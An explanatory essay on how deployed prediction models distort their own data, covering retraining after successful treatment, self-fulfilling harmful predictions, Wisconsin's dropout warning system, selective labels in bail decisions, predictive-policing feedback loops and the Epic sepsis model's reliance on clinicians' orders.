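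Even when only 5 percent of correct alerts saved a patient, the model was much worse after one retraining than in the run with no inversions. Its AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.82, and its specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44. Vaid and colleagues set the threshold in both runs to catch 90 percent of deaths, so the lower specificity means that the model raised false alarms for 73 percent of survivors instead of 56 percent. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the example of the 100 patients. Most of the decline came in the first one or two retrainings, and performance then roughly levelled off.

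*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), the version published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reports a relative loss of specificity of 9 to 39 percent after one retraining. The preprint's best-known figure, a fall from 0.44 to 0.27, is a 39 percent loss, at the top of that range. The AUROC figures come from the preprint.

The largest loss occurred in the run with the fewest saved patients, which is odd because more inversions should do more harm. Averaged over all ten periods, specificity did fall in the expected order, from 0.60 with no inversions to 0.48 when 5 percent of correct alerts saved a patient and 0.41 when half did. The baseline at the first retraining was 0.44, well below its average, so the model was doing unusually badly in that period even without inversions. The averages are probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

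In the headline runs, Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some of the patients whom the model rated as safe, so they changed the outcome to death for 1 percent of the survivors it had correctly left unflagged. This can change about as many outcomes as treatment does. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients die (again an invented figure). With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 44 percent, the model flags 900 of the deaths and leaves 3,960 survivors unflagged. Treatment then saves 45 of the 900, and neglect kills about 40 of the 3,960.

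Saving the 45 patients hardly changes the original model's specificity, because it adds only 45 false alarms to the existing 5,040. The 40 neglected patients have a larger effect because they died although they looked healthy. To keep catching 90 percent of deaths, the hospital must lower the threshold, which flags many other healthy-looking patients. Neglect could therefore explain much of the lost specificity. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining impaired the model even with little or no neglect, but successful treatment alone did not cause the fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27.

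The researchers tested two corrections. One gave the model an extra input recording whether staff had acted on a prediction for the patient, and the other removed patients from the training data if staff had acted on their predictions. In the retraining experiment, the corrections mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that depends on how many flagged patients have the outcome. They did not restore specificity. The published version concludes that no updating method seems to work in every setting.

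The example of the 100 patients shows why such corrections can fail when a system has a lot of authority. If staff treat everyone with the dangerous pattern, removing the treated patients leaves nobody with that pattern to learn from. The extra input doesn't help either, because the records contain no untreated patients with the same pattern for comparison. If staff treat only some of them, both corrections can use the records of those left untreated.

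Label inversion can also damage models that a hospital has not built yet. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first uses a model to prevent acute kidney injury and later builds a separate model to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the later model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When 5 percent of the kidney model's correct alerts were effective, 18 of those deaths became survivals, and at 50 percent, 185 did. The later model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the 5 percent rate and to 0.54 at the 50 percent rate, while its AUROC never fell by more than 0.03. The corrections helped somewhat at lower effectiveness rates and made no noticeable difference at higher ones. A developer unaware of the kidney model would have no obvious reason to suspect the data.

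In a third experiment, the hospital used both models at once. When staff acted on one model's prediction, Vaid and colleagues counted the other model's existing prediction for that patient as invalid, because the patient's condition had changed. When staff acted on 75 percent of correct alerts, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. This result depends heavily on the counting rule, since many of the "invalid" predictions might still have come true. It supports the advice to recalculate predictions after each change of treatment, but it is weak evidence of how often two models would mislead doctors.

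The study also simplifies how doctors behave. The models gave yes-or-no alerts instead of probabilities, and a fixed share of correct alerts succeeded. Real doctors might ignore alerts they find implausible and follow the ones they half expected. Hospitals also rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how well the treatment will work. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, co-senior author Girish Nadkarni warned against concluding that predictive models are unreliable and argued that they need regular maintenance.

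### Accurate models that harm patients

Measured accuracy can hold up while patients do worse, as the earlier example of a model that predicts death showed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's discrimination can hold up in this way after a single deployment, with no retraining.

In their main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment, because the therapy has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken the treatment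 away from the patients who benefited and kept it for those who did not.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each type, again with invented numbers. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the change, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing ones do, and the AUROC rises to 0.71. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the new policy caused 20 more deaths among patients for whom it had already predicted poor survival.

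A successful policy can have the opposite effect. Return to the 100 patients with a 60 percent risk, and add 100 others with a 20 percent risk. Before the hospital acts on the model, its AUROC for these two groups is 0.71. Treatment lowers the first group's risk to 30 percent and doesn't change the second group's, so 30 fewer patients deteriorate. The AUROC falls to 0.57 because the two groups' outcomes are now more alike. If a manager withdrew the model for poor discrimination, 30 more of every 200 such patients would deteriorate.

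Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC indicates harm and when it indicates benefit. Their setting has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no patient feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the model is deployed, doctors either treat everyone or treat no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. They assume that the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for only one of the two groups, and any change in AUROC comes from that group.

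| Policy after deployment | Policy before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

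The radiotherapy case is in the bottom row. Patients with a good prognosis receive the same treatment as before, so the gap between the groups can widen only if patients with a poor prognosis do worse. In the top row, only the high-risk patients' treatment changes, and a wider gap means the new treatment has hurt them.

Harm requires either withdrawing a treatment that works for a group or giving a group a treatment that makes it worse. Withdrawal is the more realistic danger, since regulators usually require evidence that a treatment works on average before doctors can use it. When doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment helps every group at least a little, the AUROC cannot fall. If doctors previously treated everyone, this policy harms any group that loses a benefit. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so even an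 excellent validation study cannot rule out harm. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

They also proved that, under the same conditions, if a model is calibrated on the historical data and remains calibrated after deployment, then its deployment did not affect outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same for every group, or it changed only where it had no effect. For the 100 patients, an estimate of 60 percent is calibrated before treatment and 30 percent after it, so a single estimate could be correct both times only if the treatment did nothing. A hospital can recalibrate the score by publishing a different number, but that number will no longer match the silent test.

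Hospitals rarely meet these conditions, because their models use many features and their doctors treated some patients and not others before the model was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work, and they recommend the table only for judging a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper testing.

Retraining makes a harmful feedback loop harder to escape. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, the hospital denies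 ECMO to such patients and they die, so a model retrained on their outcomes predicts a 0 percent chance.

In the example of the 100 patients, withholding treatment made deteriorations return, and the next model learned from them. In the ECMO example, withholding treatment produces the deaths that the model predicted, so nothing in the hospital's records contradicts the prediction. If ECMO improved enough to save transplant patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would receive it. A system that directs treatment toward high-risk patients can therefore recover from a retraining error, though patients deteriorate in the meantime, while a system that denies treatment to patients with a poor prognosis may never recover.

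### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The best field evidence comes from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which gave each middle-school student in the state's public schools a predicted chance of graduating from high school on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly a decade of the system's data. It concentrated on the scores from 8th grade (around age 13), using about 215,000 students whose outcomes were known.

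The state retrained the system every year, so its use was a real-world test of the process that Vaid and colleagues simulated. Each new model learned from the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes were known. Students take at least four years to get from 8th grade to graduation, so the effect of the scores could enter the training data only slowly. For example, the 8th-grade model for 2020–21 learned from the cohorts of 2011–12 to 2015–16. The first available scores date from 2013–14, so scores could have influenced at most three of those five cohorts.

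The system ranked students reasonably well. Nearly 97 percent of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 percent of those with a high-risk label. Its AUROC in use was 0.80, below an early estimate of 0.86, but label inversion does not appear to explain the gap. Perdomo and colleagues fitted a new model to the same kinds of student data, and it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on students excluded from its training data. That was an easier task, because the training and test students came from the same years, but the result suggests that the data still contained most of the information needed to rank students.

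The scores also consistently overstated the risk of dropping out. If schools had successfully helped the students at risk, that would cause errors in this direction, but these errors were too large for any plausible effect of the warnings to explain. Among White students who graduated at a rate of 80 percent, the system had predicted a rate of about 35 percent.

Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect of the warnings by comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off between two labels. These students are nearly alike apart from the label, so a difference in their graduation rates can be evidence of the label's effect. Being labelled high rather than moderate risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).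 The warnings may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

A second test was whether the system's past predictions contained any information about graduation beyond the student data used to make them. If the predictions had changed outcomes, adding them to a new model might have improved it, but the AUROC rose only from 0.862 to 0.863. This is weak evidence that the predictions did not change outcomes, because they varied independently of the student data only through small differences between the models used each year.

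A high-risk label could also do harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who attended Milwaukee's public schools and thought that labelling children this way meant "you're not even giving them a chance". If teachers expect less of a labelled student, the prediction could become self-fulfilling. The comparison at the cut-off would combine any such harm with any benefit from extra help. For non-White students, the estimated effect of being labelled high rather than moderate risk was an increase of 1.8 points, but the interval ran from −7 to 10.7, so moderate harm remains possible.

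### Why weakly followed advice has weak effects

Wisconsin's system had little authority. Logging on to see the scores was optional, and staff in about two-thirds of districts did so at least once a year. The state offered training and recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not prescribe how schools should act on a score or systematically record what they did.

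A prediction changes an outcome only if someone sees it, acts on it and chooses something that works. The total effect depends on multiplying the rates at which these steps happen, so it can be small even when each rate is substantial. Suppose that two-thirds of high-risk students attend schools where someone looks at the scores, half of those students get extra help because of them, and the help prevents one in five of their failures to graduate on time. (The last two figures are invented.) The warnings then prevent about 7 percent of failures in the high-risk group. If 30 percent of that group would have failed to graduate on time without the warnings, 28 percent still do with them. A model retrained on those students would produce almost the same scores as before.

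Similarly, if staff treat only one in ten of the 100 hospital patients, 57 deteriorate instead of 60, and the retrained model still flags the pattern. Its estimate drops to the 40 percent threshold only when staff treat two-thirds of the patients. Retraining on the latest records therefore cancels the treatment only if the system has enough authority to get more than two-thirds of patients treated. With less authority, retraining biases the estimate without changing the decision.

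Trials of other school warning systems also found small effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US Department of Education trial in 73 schools, about half of which were randomly assigned to receive a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement on the other outcomes measured, and they had struggled to implement the system.

Wisconsin might have gained little from better predictions even if schools had followed them closely. Perdomo and colleagues compared a model that used individual students' data with one that used only facts about their schools and districts. Among the 11 percent of students rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time when the individual model picked them and 68 percent when the other model did. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so if an intervention raised the graduation rate by 5 percentage points in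 either group, it would produce about as many extra graduates. In their view, the main obstacle was a lack of interventions that reliably worked, rather than difficulty knowing which students were at risk.

### How much has been observed

Very little of the damage from retraining has been observed in real deployments. The losses that Vaid and colleagues measured came from altered records, and the radiotherapy and ECMO cases are hypothetical. Wisconsin's deployed system is retrained yearly, but its effect on outcomes was too small or too uncertain to show whether retraining on changed outcomes does harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that successful treatment might partly explain the disappointing accuracy of a widely used sepsis alert that Wong and colleagues evaluated in 2021.

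The lack of field evidence is only weakly reassuring. Balcarcel and colleagues note that few of the many proposed intensive-care models have entered routine use, and that there is little evidence on how to update them. Even TRIPOD+AI, a widely used set of reporting guidelines for prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect a model's later performance. A hospital could therefore experience label inversion, see only a falling AUROC, and attribute the fall to a change in its patients.

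To tell these apart, a hospital needs to know how often staff acted on the predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues argue that if staff follow a model closely and it appears to overestimate risk, the treatment may be working, and the hospital might do better to extend the model's use than abandon it. If staff mostly ignore the model and its accuracy falls anyway, successful treatment is an unlikely explanation. Vaid and colleagues likewise recommend recording when a prediction influences care. The hospital has to start recording this when it deploys the model, because it cannot reliably reconstruct later which patients recovered because someone acted on a score.

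## What information is lost when human decisions are replaced?

A hospital that records which predictions its staff acted on can at least see what happened to each patient. But a court that jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned for the hearing, and a bank that rejects a loan applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when an organisation observes outcomes only for the cases it decided one way.

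Human decision-makers disagree, so one judge may release a defendant whom another would jail. The outcomes of those releases partly show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Decision-makers also leave signs of their judgement in the records, such as a blood test that a doctor ordered out of worry, and models learn from those signs. A system that takes over the decisions can remove both kinds of information.

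### Judges know things the records leave out

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the defendants whose outcomes a court observes are not a random sample, because judges chose whom to release, often using information that isn't in the data. The missing outcomes would do little harm if judges released people by lottery.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in a court's database. Fifty of them have relatives in the courtroom who promise to bring them back. If released, 10 percent of this group and half of the other 50 would miss their hearings. The judge releases only the defendants with relatives present, so the database shows 50 releases and 5 missed hearings. A model trained on it gives all 100 defendants a 10 percent risk of missing the hearing. If the court then follows the model and releases everyone, 30 of them miss their hearings.

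A validation study on the old records would have found the model well calibrated, because it could have tested the model only on people the judge had released. The same can happen at a bank where loan officers met applicants and turned down those who seemed evasive.

### Testing an algorithm on the most lenient judge's cases

Lakkaraju and colleagues devised a test, called contraction, that avoids guessing the missing outcomes. It needs a court that assigns cases to judges roughly at random, and judges who differ in how many people they release.

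Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 miss their hearings. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 do. To see how an algorithm would perform at the strict judge's release rate, the researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 releases and suppose the court had also jailed the 200 defendants with the highest predicted risk. If 100 of those 200 missed their hearings, the other 700 account for the remaining 80. The algorithm would have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with 80 missed hearings instead of 105.

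The method can only estimate the effects of jailing more defendants than the most lenient judge did. It cannot estimate what would happen if the court released more than 90 percent of defendants, because no judge did so. The estimate is also noisy if the most lenient judge handled few cases. And the 100 people whom that judge jailed stay in jail throughout the exercise, so it tests the algorithm combined with that judge's decisions, not the algorithm alone.

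Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to a very large set of New York City bail cases, comparing groups of judges ranked by leniency. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce pretrial crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Contraction cannot test the second estimate, because it involves releasing people whom judges had jailed. That estimate depends on the assumption that those people resemble released defendants with similar records.

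Their data also show how much evidence came from decisions that look like mistakes. New York's judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. Jailing these defendants might have prevented many missed hearings, but releasing them provided the direct evidence that the algorithm was right about their risk.

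### Why the court cannot repeat the test

Suppose the court is persuaded and lets the algorithm decide every case, releasing the 80 percent of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Every courtroom now applies the same rule, so no lenient judge's cases are available for another test. The court can still use contraction to test whether it should be stricter, because it sees outcomes for everyone it releases, but it can't test whether it should be more lenient or whether human judges would now do better. If it began sending text-message reminders and high-risk defendants became much more reliable, it couldn't observe the improvement in anyone the algorithm jails.

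Statisticians describe what the court has lost as overlap, or positivity. Let X be the information about a case that the algorithm uses, and let Z equal 1 if the court observes the outcome and 0 if it does not. Overlap requires that

P(Z = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x.

Every kind of case must have some chance of receiving the decision that reveals its outcome. A stricter version requires that chance to stay above some fixed positive number, so that a few observations never have to represent thousands of cases. If three judges with equal caseloads release 90, 60 and 0 percent of a certain kind of defendant, the chance of release is 0.5. Under an automatic cut-off, it is 1 for every kind of case on one side and 0 for every kind on the other.

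Human decisions can violate overlap even without an algorithm. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, give the example of child-abuse hotlines, where an agency may learn what a home visit would find only if a call worker sends someone to investigate. If experienced workers all dismiss a certain kind of call, nobody observes how those calls would have turned out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that existing methods for selective labels that compare judges help only where the judges disagree.

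Overall leniency can hide such agreement. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026), a theoretical study of research that compares judges, notes that a judge may apply different thresholds to different kinds of defendant. The judge who releases the most people might still jail nearly everyone charged with domestic violence, and contraction would then have almost no outcomes for those cases.

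De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training a model on experts' decisions where the experts agree and on observed outcomes elsewhere. Usually only one expert handles each case, so they estimate agreement by training a separate model to predict the decisions and checking whether its confident predictions depend on many experts' past decisions or only a few. In child-welfare data, this approach helped identify cases that call workers treated as high-risk but that the original training outcome, removal of the child from the home, did not capture. The approach assumes that agreement indicates correctness, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may instead share a mistake or a prejudice. It also needs experts who are still deciding cases. Once a system decides which calls to investigate, the agency can only reuse old human decisions, which become less relevant as families and services change.

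How fast this evidence disappears depends on the system's authority. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that more than 60 percent of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. Where judges can depart from the tool and some do so more than others, their decisions still provide the variation that contraction needs. If all judges follow the tool, that variation disappears, even though the tool is still legally advisory.

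### What the remaining records can show

The table compares what a court could learn about three kinds of defendant under human judges and under an automatic rule. The figures are again invented, with 100 defendants of each kind.

| Predicted risk | Released by judges | Missed hearings | Possible rate for all 100 | Released by the rule | Possible rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 9 | 9–19% | 100 | Known exactly |
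| Medium | 60 | 15 | 15–55% | 100 | Known exactly |
| High | 30 | 15 | 15–85% | 0 | 0–100% |

Calculating the range of possible rates requires no assumption about how judges chose whom to release. If judges release a share p of a group and a share q of those released miss their hearings, the rate for the whole group is between pq, if everyone in jail would have appeared, and pq + (1 − p), if none of them would have.

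In this example, the automatic rule releases more people than the judges did, and the court learns more about low- and medium-risk defendants than before. Replacing human decisions doesn't always reduce the total information, but it concentrates what remains unknown among the people the system always decides against, who have the most to lose if it is wrong.

Stronger assumptions can narrow the ranges. If judges' choices depend only on X and chance, statisticians call the data missing at random, and a researcher can let each released person stand in for similar people in jail. When judges release a quarter of some kind of defendant, each released person counts four times. This method requires overlap, meaning that judges must release some people in every group, since otherwise a group has nobody to stand in for its jailed members. The method also fails in the example of the relatives in the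 courtroom, where reweighting would still give a risk of 10 percent.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) works out what such bounds can establish about whether another algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without being less fair, a question that regulators ask. In the paper, an algorithm's results are on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no alternative could improve accuracy for either group, or fairness, without worsening another of the three. Missing outcomes make this hard to check because they affect the errors of the existing algorithm and of every alternative at once.

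Liu and colleagues solve the problem without making assumptions about how cases were selected, as long as accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means giving both groups the same decision at similar rates. Their criterion determines whether the existing yes-or-no algorithm would be on the frontier under at least one possible pattern of missing outcomes. If not, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If the data are missing at random and strict overlap holds, they can estimate the frontier itself for any measure of loss.

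The table shows why automation leaves less evidence for applying such a criterion. From the judges' records, a critic could prove that jailing all low-risk defendants would be wrong in at least 81 percent of cases, without knowing any of the missing outcomes. Nobody could use the automatic rule's own records to prove that it was wrong to jail any of the high-risk defendants, because all 100 might have missed their hearings if released.

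### Patrols that find crime where they look

In bail cases, the missing outcomes leave a gap in the data, but in policing, a model can treat unrecorded crime as no crime. If police send patrols where they have recorded the most crime, they record more crime in those places because they are there to see it. Baumann mentions PredPol, a crime prediction system that journalists found disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in the United States.

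Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process with an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose that North and South have exactly the same amount of crime, that a patrol always finds one crime wherever it goes, and that the urn starts with one ball for each. A possible first week looks like this:

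| Day | Balls (North, South) | Chance of patrolling North | Patrol goes to | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | North | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | North | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 75% | South | 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 60% | North | 4, 2 |
| 5 | 4, 2 | 67% | North | 5, 2 |

On the sixth day, the chance of patrolling North is 71 percent, and the records contain four crimes in North and one in South. More data will not correct this imbalance. Starting from one ball of each colour, the proportion of North balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Half the time, one neighbourhood ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If past policing had instead made the starting count six North balls and two South balls, North would keep receiving 75 percent of patrols on average, even though the two neighbourhoods are identical.

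Real differences in crime make the result more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds crime 60 percent of the time in North and 20 percent in South. If patrols were proportional to crime, North would get 75 percent of them. In the urn, if s is North's share of the balls, each patrol adds an average of 0.6s North balls and 0.2(1 − s) South balls, so North's share keeps rising toward 100 percent. Starting from ten balls each, and ignoring luck, the urn would hold about 270 North balls and 30 South balls after about 530 patrols. North would then get 90 percent of patrols, and its share would still be growing.

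Ensign and colleagues found a correction that uses the same patrols but discards some of the data. When a patrol finds a crime in North, the police add a ball for North with a probability equal to South's current share of the balls. When a patrol finds a crime in South, they add a ball for South with a probability equal to North's share, s. North then gains balls at a rate of 0.6s(1 − s) and South at 0.2s(1 − s). This ratio is three to one for any s between 0 and 1, so North's share settles at 75 percent.

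The correction works only while some patrols still visit South. Drawing a ball gives South a chance of being patrolled every day. If the department instead always patrolled the neighbourhood with the most balls, it would go to North every day after the first day in the table and have no data from South to correct with. Crimes that residents report are another source of information, because they enter the records wherever the police are. In Ensign and colleagues' model, these reports weaken the feedback but don't eliminate it.

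The urn model leaves out a lot, including any crime that patrols prevent. Selective data also don't always reinforce a bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) examines police searches, where officers learn whether someone is carrying contraband only by searching them. Suppose they search 100 people from group A on strong suspicion and find contraband on 40, then search 200 people from group B on weaker suspicion and find it on 50. A model based on the number of finds rates group B as the greater problem, but one that predicts whether a search will succeed rates group B as safer, because 25 percent of its searches succeeded, against 40 percent for group A. In the second case, the officers' bias against group B makes the algorithm favour it. An organisation can't tell which way its data are skewed without knowing how people made the decisions that produced them.

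### Doctors' suspicions as data

A model's training data includes inputs as well as outcomes, and in hospitals many of the inputs record what doctors decided to do. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, describe an example from earlier research on white blood cell counts. On average, patients with abnormal counts were more likely to be alive three years later than patients whose counts were normal but came from tests at unusual times. A test in the middle of the night usually means that a doctor was worried, and this sign of worry predicted death better than the test result did.

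Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could perform using such signals, drawing on billing records from 42.9 million hospitalizations at 973 US hospitals. These records list the tests, drugs and procedures that staff ordered, but not test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers trained a model on the charges from the first day of each stay, along with patient demographics and hospital information, and compared it with published models that used full electronic records.

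| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The scores are close for readmission and length of stay. For death, the gap is larger than it looks, because the billing model ranked 11 percent of patient pairs in the wrong order, against 5 percent for the full records. The comparison is rough, because the published models came from two hospitals and the billing model had little data on patients who arrived late in the day. A patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges. Some of the billing model's accuracy also came from age and other background facts, not from anything staff did. Even so, a model can evidently predict quite well without any measurements of the patient's body.

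Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe such models as looking over the clinician's shoulder. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor may rule the condition out while the model still rates the patient as high-risk because of the order. The model can still help with planning beds or staffing, where it does not matter whether the information came from the patient or the doctor, but it is much less useful for telling the doctor something new.

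Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from ordinary data leakage, in which a model trains on information recorded after the moment of prediction. An order for a blood test is already in the record when the model reads it, so standard leakage checks do not flag it. Removing orders from the inputs would not fully solve the problem, because staff who suspect a patient is getting worse also measure blood pressure and temperature more often.

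### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented example is a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released the first version in 2018. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside evaluations and found an average of 0.65. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggested that the alert's disappointing accuracy might partly reflect successful treatment, but its inputs point to a different explanation.

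In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's AUROC three times, each time with an earlier cutoff for the scores they included. The AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, and 0.62 using only scores from before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then also excluded scores from after staff had first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis). The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the model flagged only one in five of the patients who developed sepsis.

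In a study of Epic's sepsis model, staff had begun investigating or treating the patient in 85 percent of sepsis cases before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A conventional test therefore credited the model with "predicting" sepsis in many patients whom doctors were already investigating or treating. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Jenna Wiens, a co-author of the study, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", as Becker's reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients.

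The fall in the Epic model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates how much the model relied on doctors. The earlier cutoff also leaves less information of every kind, with a median of 22 orders in the record instead of 79. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's drop reflects its greater dependence on what staff did. That is a rough estimate from one hospital and two models.

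Other evidence suggests that the early model's warnings came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), a study of two county emergency departments, found a median warning time of zero minutes. Formal sepsis criteria are also a late target for a model to predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met a standard definition of sepsis.

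Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning ahead of the staff's first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Hospital prediction models therefore need not share the early model's weakness.

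However, the hospitals in this study were already showing staff the updated model's alerts. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if they had received cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could be counted as correct partly because it prompted a doctor to order both. The researchers think this effect was small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model, and staff had already been receiving the old model's alerts.

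A silent test avoids that difficulty. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one on the updated model at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. Under the sepsis definition Wong and colleagues used, the AUROC was 0.89. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics didn't lower it, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. They nevertheless report in their discussion that performance didn't deteriorate significantly before doctors recognised sepsis.

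The lactate result does not prove that the updated model depends on doctors' suspicions. In the same analysis, a separate measure of the model's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the exclusion changed the mix of patients as well as the information available. Yang and colleagues warn that such before-and-after differences alone cannot measure how much clinical judgement contributes. Still, Dutta and colleagues' results are less reassuring than their discussion implies.

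A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is evaluated by patient or by individual score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 for the updated model when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they evaluated every score separately. A nurse checking the screen sees the current score, which may not be the patient's highest.

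### If staff waited for the alert

All these evaluations took place in hospitals where doctors and nurses were still looking for sepsis themselves. If a model relies partly on their orders, and staff begin to wait for its alert before ordering anything, the model will lose some of the information that made it accurate. This is an inference from how the models work, and none of these studies observed it happening.

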